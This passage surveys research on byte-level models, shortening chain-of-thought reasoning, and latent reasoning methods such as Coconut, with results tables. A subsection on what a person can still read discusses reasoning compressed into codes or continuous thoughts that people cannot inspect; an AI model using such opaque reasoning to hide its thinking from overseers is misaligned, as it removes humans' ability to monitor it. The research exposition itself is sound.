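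In October 2026, Wang and colleagues returned to plain transformers without patches, training models with up to three billion parameters. With the hashed embeddings from BLT and an improved training method, their byte models predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters. Running a token model's layers four times closed most of that gap. When the training computation was equal, the token models were better. Much of the benefit of bytes therefore seems to come from the extra computation that longer sequences require. Written reasoning steps similarly give a model more passes through its layers.

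These plain models also formed their own units. When one of them copied a string of words with the spaces removed, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the words. Wang and colleagues then averaged the vectors within each local group and ran 7 of the model's 28 layers on only the averages, which cut the number of vectors in those layers to about a quarter. Without retraining, the byte model did almost as well as before, while a token model given the same change performed much worse.

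## Can written reasoning be shortened without losing accuracy?

Writing out its reasoning gives a model more computation, but every token takes time to generate. FAIR therefore also tried to shorten the written steps, in projects that kept some or all of the reasoning in tokens. On mazes, its researchers cut the steps by about half and accuracy rose. On mathematics problems, they cut the steps by at most about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply when they replaced all of the text.

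### A* search as a series of tokens

The first of these projects was Searchformer, from February 2024. In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained transformers to find shortest paths through mazes by imitating A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard search algorithm. For each free square it finds, A* totals the steps from the start and the estimated steps left. In a maze, the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Squares found but not yet explored form the frontier. A* repeatedly takes the frontier square with the lowest total, closes it, and adds its free neighbors to the frontier.

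Lehnert and colleagues record each of these actions as five tokens: "create" or "close", two coordinates, the steps taken and the estimated steps left. In their 3×3 example, the start is at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0):

| Tokens | What A* does |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Puts the start on the frontier |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Explores the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Finds its only free neighbor |
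| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Explores that square |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Finds a neighbor with a total of 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Finds another with the same total |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Breaks the tie and explores (0, 0) |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Finds the goal |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Takes the goal from the frontier and stops |

The path comes next, written as "plan 0 2", "plan 0 1", "plan 0 0" and "plan 1 0". In this example, the search takes 45 tokens and the path takes 12. In larger puzzles, a search can take thousands of tokens.

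An encoder processes the maze description, and a decoder learns to produce the search and then the path, using the ordinary next-token loss. In over 90% of test mazes, these models reproduced A*'s entire output without a wrong token. Models trained on paths alone needed far more training data to do well and fell further behind as the mazes grew. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) later compared the two kinds of model in *Dualformer*, giving each 64 attempts per maze. The path-only model found a shortest path in 72.0% of 15×15 mazes but only 30.0% of 30×30 mazes. The model that wrote out its search found one in 94.6% and 93.3%, respectively.

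### Retraining on shorter searches

Lehnert and colleagues then tried to get the model to search less than A* does. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Meta FAIR researchers first trained a model on searches in which A* broke ties at random, so it learned to write different searches for the same puzzle. They then sampled 32 answers from the model for each training puzzle. If the shortest answer with an optimal solution was shorter than the original A* example, it replaced that example in the training data. They fine-tuned the model on the new data and repeated the process twice to produce a model called Searchformer.

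| Model | Parameters | Sokoban puzzles solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 million | 86.8% |
| Solution only | About 750 million | 92.2% |
| Imitates A* | 45 million | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, after three rounds | 45 million | 93.7% |

Among answers that ended in an optimal solution, Searchformer's searches were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. When Su and colleagues repeated Searchformer's procedure for three rounds and averaged over all answers, the searches became only 9% shorter, going from 3,600 to 3,283 tokens.

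Searchformer, a transformer, improved on the reasoning it learned from, though only on the narrow task of solving Sokoban puzzles. It isn't a faster way to solve them, because it needs a full pass through the network for each token, and Lehnert and colleagues acknowledge that simple conventional programs solve these puzzles easily.

### Do the steps have to be correct?

A program can check every step of a search written in this format. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) built such a checker in *Beyond Semantics* and ran it on the maze models that Lehnert and colleagues had trained. In a significant number of cases, the model wrote a search that broke A*'s rules but still gave a correct path.

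Valmeekam and colleagues also trained their own models, with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes. For one version they swapped the searches around, so that each maze came with the search for a different maze but its own correct path. They did this with two kinds of maze and tested each model on the kind it had trained on:

| Searches in the training data | Mazes without loops | Searchformer-style mazes |
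|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% solved | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped searches never wrote a valid search, yet they solved more mazes than the models trained on correct examples. This may be partly because about a third of the latter's searches were malformed across all the test mazes, compared with 4% to 10% for the others. But irrelevant searches still raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%, so most of the benefit can't come from their content. The extra computation is one possible explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize consistency, because accuracy dropped when they swapped only some of the searches and recovered when they swapped nearly all of them. They report largely similar results for Qwen3-8B, a much larger pretrained model fine-tuned on A* searches described in ordinary language.

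Further training can weaken the link between the search and the answer. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct searches solved 89.1% of Searchformer-style mazes, up from 56.2%. But the share of its correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

### Dualformer: dropping parts of the search at random

Searchformer needs millions of sampled answers to make its searches shorter. Dualformer, which FAIR presented in October 2024, gets there in a single round of training by deleting parts of the A* examples. There are four levels of deletion, each of which includes the ones before it. Applied to the 3×3 maze, they leave the following:

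| Level | What it removes | Search tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 45 |
| 1 | All "close" steps | 25 |
| 2 | The costs as well | 15 |
| 3 | A random 30% of the "create" steps as well | About 10 |
| 4 | The whole search | 0 |

Each time a maze comes up in training, the program randomly chooses how much of the search to remove. It keeps the full search 45% of the time, uses each of the first three levels of removal about 17% of the time, and removes the whole search 5% of the time. The model may therefore learn from several versions of the same example.

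The first token of the answer determines whether the trained model writes out a search before giving the path. The user can supply "create" to make it write the search, which Su and colleagues call slow mode, or "plan" to make it skip the search, which they call fast mode. In auto mode, the model picks the first token itself. The user cannot set the length of the search, but searches in slow mode are usually short because many of those in the training examples were.

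| Model | 30×30 mazes solved optimally | Search tokens | Sokoban solved optimally | Search tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 30.0% | 0 | 86.8% | 0 |
| Dualformer, fast | 80.0% | 0 | 94.8% | 0 |
| Full A* search | 93.3% | 1,538 | 92.9% | 3,600 |
| Dualformer, slow | 97.6% | 854 | 94.5% | 1,482 |
| Dualformer, auto | 96.6% | 617 | 94.0% | 494 |

The published Sokoban results for fast mode list optimal solutions as more common than solutions of any kind, which is impossible. The two columns were presumably switched, so the table here swaps them back.

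In slow mode, Dualformer was more accurate than the model trained on full searches and wrote about half as much. More surprisingly, in fast mode it gives no reasoning but still does far better than a model trained without any. It seems to have learned something about mazes from training on searches that it can use without writing one out. In Sokoban, a model trained this way did not do measurably better when it wrote out the search.

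These scores count a puzzle as solved if any of 64 answers is optimal, which hides some unreliability. If at least three must be optimal, the fast mode's score on 30×30 mazes drops from 80.0% to 66.0%, and the slow mode's from 97.6% to 93.2%.

Dualformer also hasn't learned A* in any general sense. Su and colleagues trained a version on 20×20 mazes in which 30% to 50% of the squares were walls. It solved nearly all new mazes of that kind but none with only 10% or 20% walls, which A* solves easily.

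Su and colleagues then applied the idea to mathematics. They took 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and had a larger Llama model write four detailed solutions to each. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on these solutions, deleting each intermediate step with a fixed probability. At a deletion probability of 30%, Llama's accuracy rose from 19.7% to 20.5% and its solutions shrank from 548 to 515 tokens. Mistral did best at 10%, where its accuracy rose from 16.9% to 18.6% and its solutions were 4% shorter. The improvements in accuracy and length are both small. The researchers knew which parts of an A* search were bookkeeping because its structure is fixed, but they deleted steps from the mathematical solutions without knowing which ones were needed.

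### Token Assorted: replacing text with codes

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compresses reasoning steps instead of deleting them. A small encoder is trained to turn each stretch of 16 text tokens into a vector. As in Quant-LCM, the vector is matched to an entry in a codebook, which here is learned and has 1,024 entries. The entry's number becomes a new token, called a discrete latent token, which the language model can read and write like any other. A decoder learns to reconstruct the 16 text tokens from the entry and the question, which helps the entries carry useful information.

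The team then fine-tunes a language model on solutions that begin with codes and continue in words. In each example, a random number of text tokens at the start of the reasoning, always a multiple of 16 and at most 256, is replaced with one code for every 16 tokens. Varying the number helps the model learn what the codes mean, because they appear next to many different parts of the text.

The gains were large on artificial puzzles. For mazes with locked doors and keys, the share solved within ten attempts rose from 43% with written steps to 62.8%, and average output fell from 1,312 to 375 tokens. On ProsQA, a set of logic problems, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 96.2% and output fell from 49 to 11 tokens.

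In mathematics, Su and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset called MetaMathQA and averaged their accuracy over seven tests:

| Model | Written reasoning | Tokens | Codes and text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.1% | 655 | 17.8% | 518 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 643 | 28.1% | 514 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 579 | 37.9% | 514 |

One of the seven tests, from China's college entrance exam, has only 30 questions. The 8B model got four more right with codes, and excluding that test reduces its average gain from 4.5 points to 3.0. The gain also depends on the training data. When the team used DART-MATH, which concentrates on harder problems, the 8B model scored 40.8% with codes and 40.4% with written reasoning, though its output was still 14% shorter with codes. Codes therefore save some tokens without reducing accuracy, but better training data can produce most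 of the same accuracy gain.

In one experiment, Su and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning text with codes. The 8B model's average fell to 15.0%, less than half of what it scored with written reasoning. Replacing the text gradually during training was hardly better, at 15.8%. Su and colleagues think the words their method normally keeps help the model connect the codes to the language it already knows. The method works only if the model still writes out most of the solution.

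### What a person can still read

The three projects leave very different amounts of the reasoning open to inspection:

| Method | What it discards | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Searchformer | Some of A*'s search steps | Every remaining step, with its costs |
| Dualformer, slow | Explored squares, costs and some of the squares found, in varying amounts | Often just a partial list of squares |
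| Dualformer, fast | The whole search | Only the path |
| Token Assorted | The wording of the first steps | The later steps in full, the first ones only through a decoder |

One example in Token Assorted asks how many ways there are to choose 2 things from 15. The model writes five codes, then the formula in ordinary notation, then the answer, 105. A reader can check the calculation but can't tell what reasoning the codes represent.

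Su and colleagues say that the decoder reduces safety concerns about opaque reasoning because it can turn the codes back into text. This helps only up to a point, because a code can distinguish only 1,024 cases, far too few to specify 16 words exactly. The decoder has to infer the rest from the question and from what solutions usually contain, so it may well produce a plausible sentence with the wrong number in it. The decoder also learned from solutions in the training data, and the language model might come to use a code differently when it generates its own solutions.

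### Larger models and shorter codes

Researchers elsewhere have since tried to replace more of the text. Each code in *Token Assorted* covers 16 tokens, but *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) compresses stretches of varying length. It turns each stretch into a weighted mixture of real words' embeddings, which keeps the result close to vectors the model can already use.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the entire chain of thought with codes, in models of up to eight billion parameters. The method turns the written reasoning into an image, compresses the image with a text-recognition model and matches the resulting vectors to a codebook. This makes the reasoning up to 20 times shorter. During reinforcement learning, a decoder translates the codes into text, and the model receives a reward if a second language model can reach the right answer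 from that text. The reward encourages codes that decode to useful explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the model itself relied on those explanations.

Chang and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than earlier latent methods on five mathematics tests, but those earlier methods can be much less accurate than written reasoning. On grade-school problems, Qwen3-4B scored 40.0% with one of them, CoLaR, and 83.1% with written reasoning.

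The strongest evidence that codes can replace text comes from IBM. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds 64 initially meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary and lets the model write a sequence of up to 128 of them before it answers. In the first stage of training, each example contains the question, a written solution, a series of the new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so the answer can use the solution only through the new tokens. The model then learns to produce these tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards token sequences that lead to good answers.

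These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the average length of the whole output, including the answer:

| Training | MATH-500 | Tokens | GPQA-Diamond (science) | Tokens | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 85.8% | 394 | 39.4% | 499 | 18.9% | 2,745 |
| Written reasoning | 92.6% | 1,671 | 51.5% | 1,382 | 25.6% | 9,343 |
| New tokens | 90.8% | 144 | 50.5% | 174 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

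On MATH-500, the new tokens lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points and made the output more than 11 times shorter. Both the choice of tokens and their order affected accuracy. It was only 78.6% when Ramji and colleagues inserted identical "pause" tokens instead, and it fell by 7.8 points when they shuffled the model's new tokens before it answered. But the tokens don't come with a decoder, so a person can't read this reasoning.

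The comparison is limited because Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, which produces longer reasoning. The AIME results also suggest that the new tokens aren't enough for hard problems. The model could write at most 128 of them, so on average at least 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens were part of the answer, where it could continue reasoning in words.

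## How does Coconut train a model to reason without writing its steps?

The compression methods shortened the reasoning, but the model still chose each piece of it from a fixed list of words or codes. Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, instead feeds the model's last hidden state directly back in as the next input. Hao and colleagues trained it by gradually removing the written steps from worked solutions. With GPT-2, Coconut did far better than written reasoning on one logic test and clearly worse on arithmetic word problems. But in control experiments, models trained with the same gradual removal and no continuous thoughts did almost as well on the logic test, which indicates that nearly all of the gain there came from the gradual removal.

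### Language mode and latent mode

In language mode, a Coconut model works like any other language model. Two added tokens mark the start and end of latent mode, in which the model takes its last hidden state as the next input instead of a token's embedding. Hao and colleagues call this hidden state a continuous thought. It needs no conversion in the small GPT-2 they used for their main experiments, because that model's hidden states and embeddings have the same length.

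One arithmetic problem, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, use as an example, is about a woman called Carmen. She needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How long does she spend on them? The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model with six continuous thoughts, h₁ to h₆, processes this sequence instead:

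| Position | Input | Use of the final hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Embeddings of its tokens | None |
| Opening marker | The marker's embedding | Becomes h₁ |
| Thoughts 1 to 5 | h₁ to h₅ | Become h₂ to h₆ |
| Thought 6 | h₆ | None |
| Closing marker | The marker's embedding | Predicts the first token of the answer |
| Answer | Embeddings of its tokens | Predicts the rest of the answer |

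The program inserts the opening marker right after the question and the closing marker after a fixed number of thoughts. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that predicted after each thought whether to stop. The two methods worked about equally well, so they kept the fixed number, which is simpler.

### Replacing the steps stage by stage

Nobody has examples of good continuous thoughts for a model to imitate. Hao and colleagues therefore start from written solutions and replace them in stages, a procedure they call a curriculum. In stage 0, the model learns to write out the whole solution. In stage k, k × c continuous thoughts take the place of the first k written steps, where c is the number of thoughts per step. With c = 2, the setting for arithmetic, Carmen's problem goes through these stages:

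| Stage | Between the question and the answer | Text that counts toward the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 | All three equations and the answer |
| 1 | Two thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70 | The last two equations and the answer |
| 2 | Four thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70 | The last equation and the answer |
| 3 | Six thoughts | The answer |

Some arithmetic solutions have more than three steps, so a final stage keeps the six thoughts and deletes whatever text is left.

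The loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the remaining text. In stage 2, for example, it is:

penalty = −log p(30 + 40 = 70, then the answer | question, h₁ to h₄)

The training loss has no term that compares the thoughts with the equations they replaced. Training rewards a thought only if it makes the later text easier to predict. In stage 1, the first two thoughts could hold the number 30, which the model will need for the last equation, part of the next multiplication, or anything else that helps. A continuous thought is therefore not a compressed copy of the missing step, although people can sometimes decode an intermediate result from it.

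The model learns to produce useful thoughts because each one is a smooth function of the one before. The training program can calculate how a slight change in h₁ would affect h₂, the later thoughts and the penalty, and adjust the parameters accordingly. Choosing a token between thoughts would interrupt this calculation, since a slight change in a thought usually doesn't change which token is chosen.

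For the logic tests, Hao and colleagues used one thought per step and six stages after the first. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports five passes over the training data per stage and 50 in total, so the model trains for the last 20 passes with every step replaced. The optimizer, the program that updates the parameters, restarts at each new stage.

### Why training is slow

An ordinary model can train on a whole passage in one pass, but Coconut needs n + 1 passes for a passage with n thoughts, because it must compute each thought before using it as an input. With six thoughts, the first pass covers the question and the opening marker and produces the first thought, h₁. The second pass uses h₁ to produce h₂, and so on up to h₆. A seventh pass then covers the closing marker and the remaining text, where the program computes the loss.

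The program can store earlier results, so it doesn't repeat much work, but it has to run the passes one after another, which makes poor use of a GPU's ability to work in parallel. To update the parameters, it has to go back through the same chain in reverse. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found that training time grows in proportion to the number of such steps. The published code, Facebook Research's *Coconut*, is set up for four A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, for a model with only 124 million parameters.

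Coconut generates answers faster than a model that writes its steps, because it uses fewer thoughts than the written steps have tokens, and each thought takes about as long as a token. On one A100 GPU, Coconut took 0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem, compared with 0.26 seconds for a model that writes its steps and 0.03 seconds for one that answers immediately.

### Three tests

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 separately for each of three tests.

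GSM8k consists of grade-school word problems like Carmen's. The 1,319 test problems are real, but most of the roughly 386,000 training problems come from a synthetic set made for *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The training solutions are bare equations with hardly any of the fluency tokens that Coconut is meant to save, so GSM8k is a demanding test for it.

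ProntoQA is a true-or-false test about made-up categories. The model has to use statements such as "Zumpuses are gorpuses" and "Every lorpus is floral" to work out whether Stella, a zumpus, is "not floral".

Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require more planning. In one question, the model is given 23 statements and has to decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Three of the statements lead to the answer: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. Others don't help, such as the statement that every terpus is a fompus. On average, a question has 23 names and categories with 36 links between them, and the shortest route to the answer takes 3.8 links. A model that writes its steps has to commit to one link at a time and may reach a dead end.

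These are the results, with each continuous thought counted as one token:

| Method | GSM8k | Tokens | ProntoQA | Tokens | ProsQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 93.8% | 3.0 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 98.8% | 92.5 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 99.8% | 9.0 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

On GSM8k, Coconut was twice as accurate as answering directly but nearly nine percentage points less accurate than writing out the steps. ProntoQA is too easy to distinguish the methods well. Coconut did strikingly well on ProsQA, solving nearly every problem, while writing out the steps hardly helped.

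Other researchers have reproduced the pattern. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut models scored 33.1% on GSM8k, compared with 41.6% for written reasoning, and 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 74.2%. But part of the gap on ProsQA may come from a weak baseline. In *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), a stronger version of written reasoning reached 85.3% on the validation questions, while Coconut scored 99%.

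Unlike the written-reasoning model, Coconut uses continuous thoughts and learns from solutions whose steps are gradually removed. Two earlier methods make it possible to separate the effects of these two differences.

### Implicit chain of thought

Coconut's curriculum comes from work on implicit chain of thought, in which a model trains on written steps but later answers without writing any. The 2023 version needed several networks, including one that learned to write out its reasoning and another that learned to predict the first one's hidden states from the question alone. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got better results by deleting the reasoning token by token during training, starting from the beginning.

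For 12 × 34, the written steps are 48 + 360, and the answer is 408. (The researchers write all numbers backwards, which makes the digits easier to predict.) The model first learns to produce both the steps and the answer. Training then continues without the first digit of the steps, then without the first two, and so on until the model has to give the answer straight after the question. Afterwards, GPT-2 multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. When trained only on questions and answers, it was correct 29% of the time with four-digit numbers and 0% with nine-digit ones.

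Written steps can help a model both while it answers and while it trains. Implicit chain of thought uses them only in training. When answering, the model has to fit the calculation into its 12 layers, although it can spread the work over all the positions in the question. Deng and colleagues suspect that deleting steps from the end worked much worse because the last steps depend on earlier ones, and the model has only a few positions near the answer in which to compute them.

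The training is fragile. Deleting eight tokens per pass through the data worked for multiplication, but deleting 16 didn't. Deng and colleagues also had to reset the optimizer after each deletion and, about 2% of the time, delete more tokens than scheduled to make the next stage less of a jump. Even with these measures, one of two runs on a faster schedule failed completely, though the runs differed only in their random starting point.

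On GSM8k, GPT-2 reached 30% this way, compared with 41% for written reasoning and 13% for direct answers in the same experiments.

### Pause tokens

In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave models extra computation without extra text to learn from. They added copies of a meaningless "pause" token after the question and ignored the model's output until the last pause token. With ten pause tokens, every layer computes at ten more positions before the answer begins.

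Pause tokens are all known in advance, so the model can process them in parallel. They add computation but no sequential steps. A continuous thought also adds a position, but its input is the final hidden state from the previous pass, so it adds a sequential step as well. Comparing the two therefore measures how much it helps to feed the hidden state back.

Pause tokens worked best when the model was trained with them from the start. When Goyal and colleagues used them in both pretraining and fine-tuning, a one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on a test of finding answers in a text, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8k. When they added pause tokens only in fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and less common, and the GSM8k score fell. Hao and colleagues also added them only in fine-tuning, which put pause tokens at a disadvantage in their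 tests.

Pause tokens may also help by changing what the model learns at neighboring positions. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) studied a small Qwen model fine-tuned on arithmetic solutions with a pause after each step. A simple classifier could identify the current step from the hidden state just before the pause 28% of the time, about twice as often as without pauses. The paper's proposed explanation is that this position no longer has to predict how the next step begins.

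### What the control experiments show

Hao and colleagues tested versions of Coconut with one ingredient missing or replaced:

| Version | Written steps removed gradually | Before the answer | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | Nothing | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Pause tokens only | No | Pause tokens | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Coconut without the curriculum | No | Thoughts | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
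| Curriculum without thoughts | Yes | Nothing | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum with pause tokens | Yes | Pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Implicit chain of thought | Yes, token by token | Nothing | 30.0% | 99.8% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | Yes | Thoughts | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

Continuous thoughts did not help without the curriculum. A model trained with them from the start, using only questions and answers, scored lower on GSM8k than one that answered directly. On ProntoQA it scored 52.4%, little better than guessing. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) treats these low scores as evidence that the training is fragile.

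On ProsQA, the curriculum explains almost all of the difference in accuracy. Every version trained with it scored at least 95.5%, compared with about 76% for those trained without it. Adding continuous thoughts to the curriculum gained 1.5 percentage points, or seven or eight of the 500 test questions, and implicit chain of thought, which uses no continuous thoughts, scored higher still. Hao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning in latent space has a clear advantage on tasks that require planning, and they interpret the thoughts as a search along several paths at once. The first conclusion holds only if "reasoning in latent space" includes the computation inside a model's layers when it answers immediately. They acknowledge that computing capacity may not be what limits GPT-2 on the two logic tests.

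The researchers also offer a plausible reason why the curriculum helps. A model trained on full written solutions practices predicting the next step, which makes it shortsighted. Once the first steps are missing from the training text, the model has to predict a later step directly from the question, so it learns to look further ahead. In an experiment that supports this, they trained a version of Coconut that kept practicing all the stages, then made it write out every step on ProsQA. Although it used no continuous thoughts during this test, it was more accurate and invented fewer links than the model trained only on written reasoning.

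The results on GSM8k were different. The curriculum alone gained about 5 points over direct answers, pause tokens added another 2.5, and replacing the pause tokens with continuous thoughts added another 10. Feeding the hidden state back therefore helped most, which makes sense for arithmetic because one step often needs the result of the step before.

Even here, it's uncertain how much the continuous thoughts contribute. Implicit chain of thought, which deletes the written steps more gradually, scored 30.0%, only about four points below Coconut. Hao and colleagues suggest that this finer schedule and a few other training tricks explain why it beat Coconut's coarser curriculum without thoughts, which scored 21.6%. They didn't combine the finer schedule with continuous thoughts, so the thoughts might add much less than 10 points to a better curriculum.

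If continuous thoughts work like written steps, a longer chain should help. On GSM8k, accuracy rose steadily as Hao and colleagues went from zero to one to two thoughts per step. With three, it dropped slightly and varied more between runs, because the loss jumped when training added three new thoughts at once. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* reports no benefit from even longer chains. Its Coconut models scored 32.65% with both six and 21 thoughts, while the speed-up shrank from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. The lack of benefit may be due more to the difficulty of training long chains than to any limit on what they could compute.

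### Taking the thoughts away after training

Another way to find out whether a model needs its thoughts is to remove them once training is over. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, retrained several versions with GPT-2 and did this:

| Model | ProsQA | Without thoughts | GSM8k | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
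| Curriculum with pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The first row agrees with the control experiments that Coconut's thoughts make no real difference on ProsQA but a large one on GSM8k. The drop to 7.7% exaggerates their value, though, since a model trained without thoughts from the start scored 21.6%. Some of the loss must come from the model being in a situation it was no longer used to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the format intact and replaced the thoughts with an average one. Accuracy fell by 26 points on GSM8k and didn't change on the logic tests.

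The model in the last row, which sometimes trained on examples from other stages, surprisingly did better on GSM8k when Aswal and colleagues removed its thoughts. This is probably because it had kept its ability to write out equations and went back to doing so. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of their model trained on written reasoning.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models that could answer directly, write out their steps or use continuous thoughts, so that all three shared the same training data. When they trained GPT-2 this way with Coconut's method, direct answers and continuous thoughts were equally accurate on both logic tests. On GSM8k, direct answers scored 0.3 points higher than continuous thoughts, and written reasoning scored 19.2 points higher.

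The GSM8k result is hard to reconcile with the 10 points that continuous thoughts gained in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Learning three ways of answering at once may have weakened the model's use of continuous thoughts, or the direct answers may have benefited from training alongside written steps, much as they do in implicit chain of thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the same test with CODI, a later method in which a model that reasons in words guides one that uses continuous thoughts. With CODI, continuous thoughts scored 5.9 points higher than direct answers on GSM8k, so they can help with arithmetic with the right training.

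A model can also be trained to depend on its continuous thoughts for ProsQA, the test designed to show their value. Coconut's loss includes the final answer at every stage, which gives the model many chances to learn a shortcut from question to answer. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tests a remedy. In the early stages, the model trains only on the next step, without the rest of the solution, and later stages reuse examples from earlier ones. Adding noise to this model's thoughts cut its accuracy to about 4%, so it was using them. Without noise it scored 93.6%, below the 97.8% that GPT-2 reached with ordinary Coconut, which left it free to ignore its thoughts.

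## Do continuous thoughts explore several paths at once?

Hao and colleagues proposed that Coconut succeeds on ProsQA because one continuous thought can hold several possible next steps, which lets the model search along several paths at once. A later proof confirms that a vector can do this, and small transformers trained from scratch on such problems seem to learn it. The evidence is much weaker for GPT-2, the model used for the original claim, because models that feed no thoughts back as input show the same pattern, and GPT-2's answers on ProsQA hardly depend on its continuous thoughts.

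### Reading a search tree out of Coconut

A greedy search follows whichever option looks best at each step. A breadth-first search explores every option one step from the start, then every option two steps away, and so on.

To see which options a thought contained, Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words after only one or two thoughts by inserting the closing marker. Coconut had learned in earlier training stages to write out the remaining steps from such a point, and each of those steps starts with "Every" and the name of a category. The researchers recorded the probability of each name. A name like "lempus" consists of several tokens, so they multiplied the tokens' probabilities. For example, token probabilities of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.92 would give the name a probability of 0.33.

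In one ProsQA question, Alex belongs to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one continuous thought, Coconut gave lempus the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which is one link beyond grimpus. A greedy search would have stayed on the lempus branch. When Coconut had to switch to words after one thought, it wrote a path to an irrelevant category, but after two thoughts it solved the problem. The model trained on written reasoning reached a dead end and invented a link.

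Across the test set, the model spread its probability over several candidates after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second. Hao and colleagues think that waiting to choose helps because a category near the end of its chain is easier to judge, and the model did separate right from wrong categories more clearly there.

These probabilities show that the model hasn't settled on one category after the first thought, but not that it is following four paths. An ordinary model also divides its probability between "left" and "right" when it is unsure. A model that recomputed the answer from the question at every pass could also favor lempus first and rorpus later.

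### A proof that one vector can hold a search

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies graph reachability, a general form of the problem behind ProsQA. A graph consists of nodes joined by one-way links. Given a starting node and two candidates, the model has to decide which candidate can be reached from the starting node by following the links.

They proved that a transformer with two layers can solve this with continuous thoughts. They chose the parameters by hand so that each thought is a sum of embeddings:

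thought c = (1/√N) × sum of the embeddings of the N nodes within c links of the start

They call such a sum a superposition. Take the earlier ProsQA question about whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, and keep only four of its statements: Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, every terpus is a fompus, and every brimpus is a lempus. The thoughts would be:

| Thought | Nodes in the sum | Weight of each |
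|---|---|---|
| Start | Tom | 1.00 |
| 1 | Tom, terpus | 0.71 |
| 2 | Tom, terpus, brimpus, fompus | 0.50 |
| 3 | Tom, terpus, brimpus, fompus, lempus | 0.45 |

The first layer copies both nodes of every link into the vector of a marker token that follows it. In the second layer, the current thought attends to each link whose starting node it already contains, and adds the node at the other end. A feed-forward network then removes weak noise and makes the weights equal. To answer, the model checks which candidate is in the last thought. Here lempus has a weight of 0.45 and scrompus has none.

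The number of continuous thoughts needed is about the graph's diameter D, the number of links in the longest of the shortest routes between its nodes. For written reasoning, the best method known for a transformer with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. For a graph with 23 nodes, the ProsQA average, n² is 529, while D is only a few.

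Zhu and colleagues proved that D continuous steps are enough, but none of the work compared here proves that written reasoning needs close to n² steps. A written method that takes fewer steps might exist, and the researchers leave the search for a lower bound to future work.

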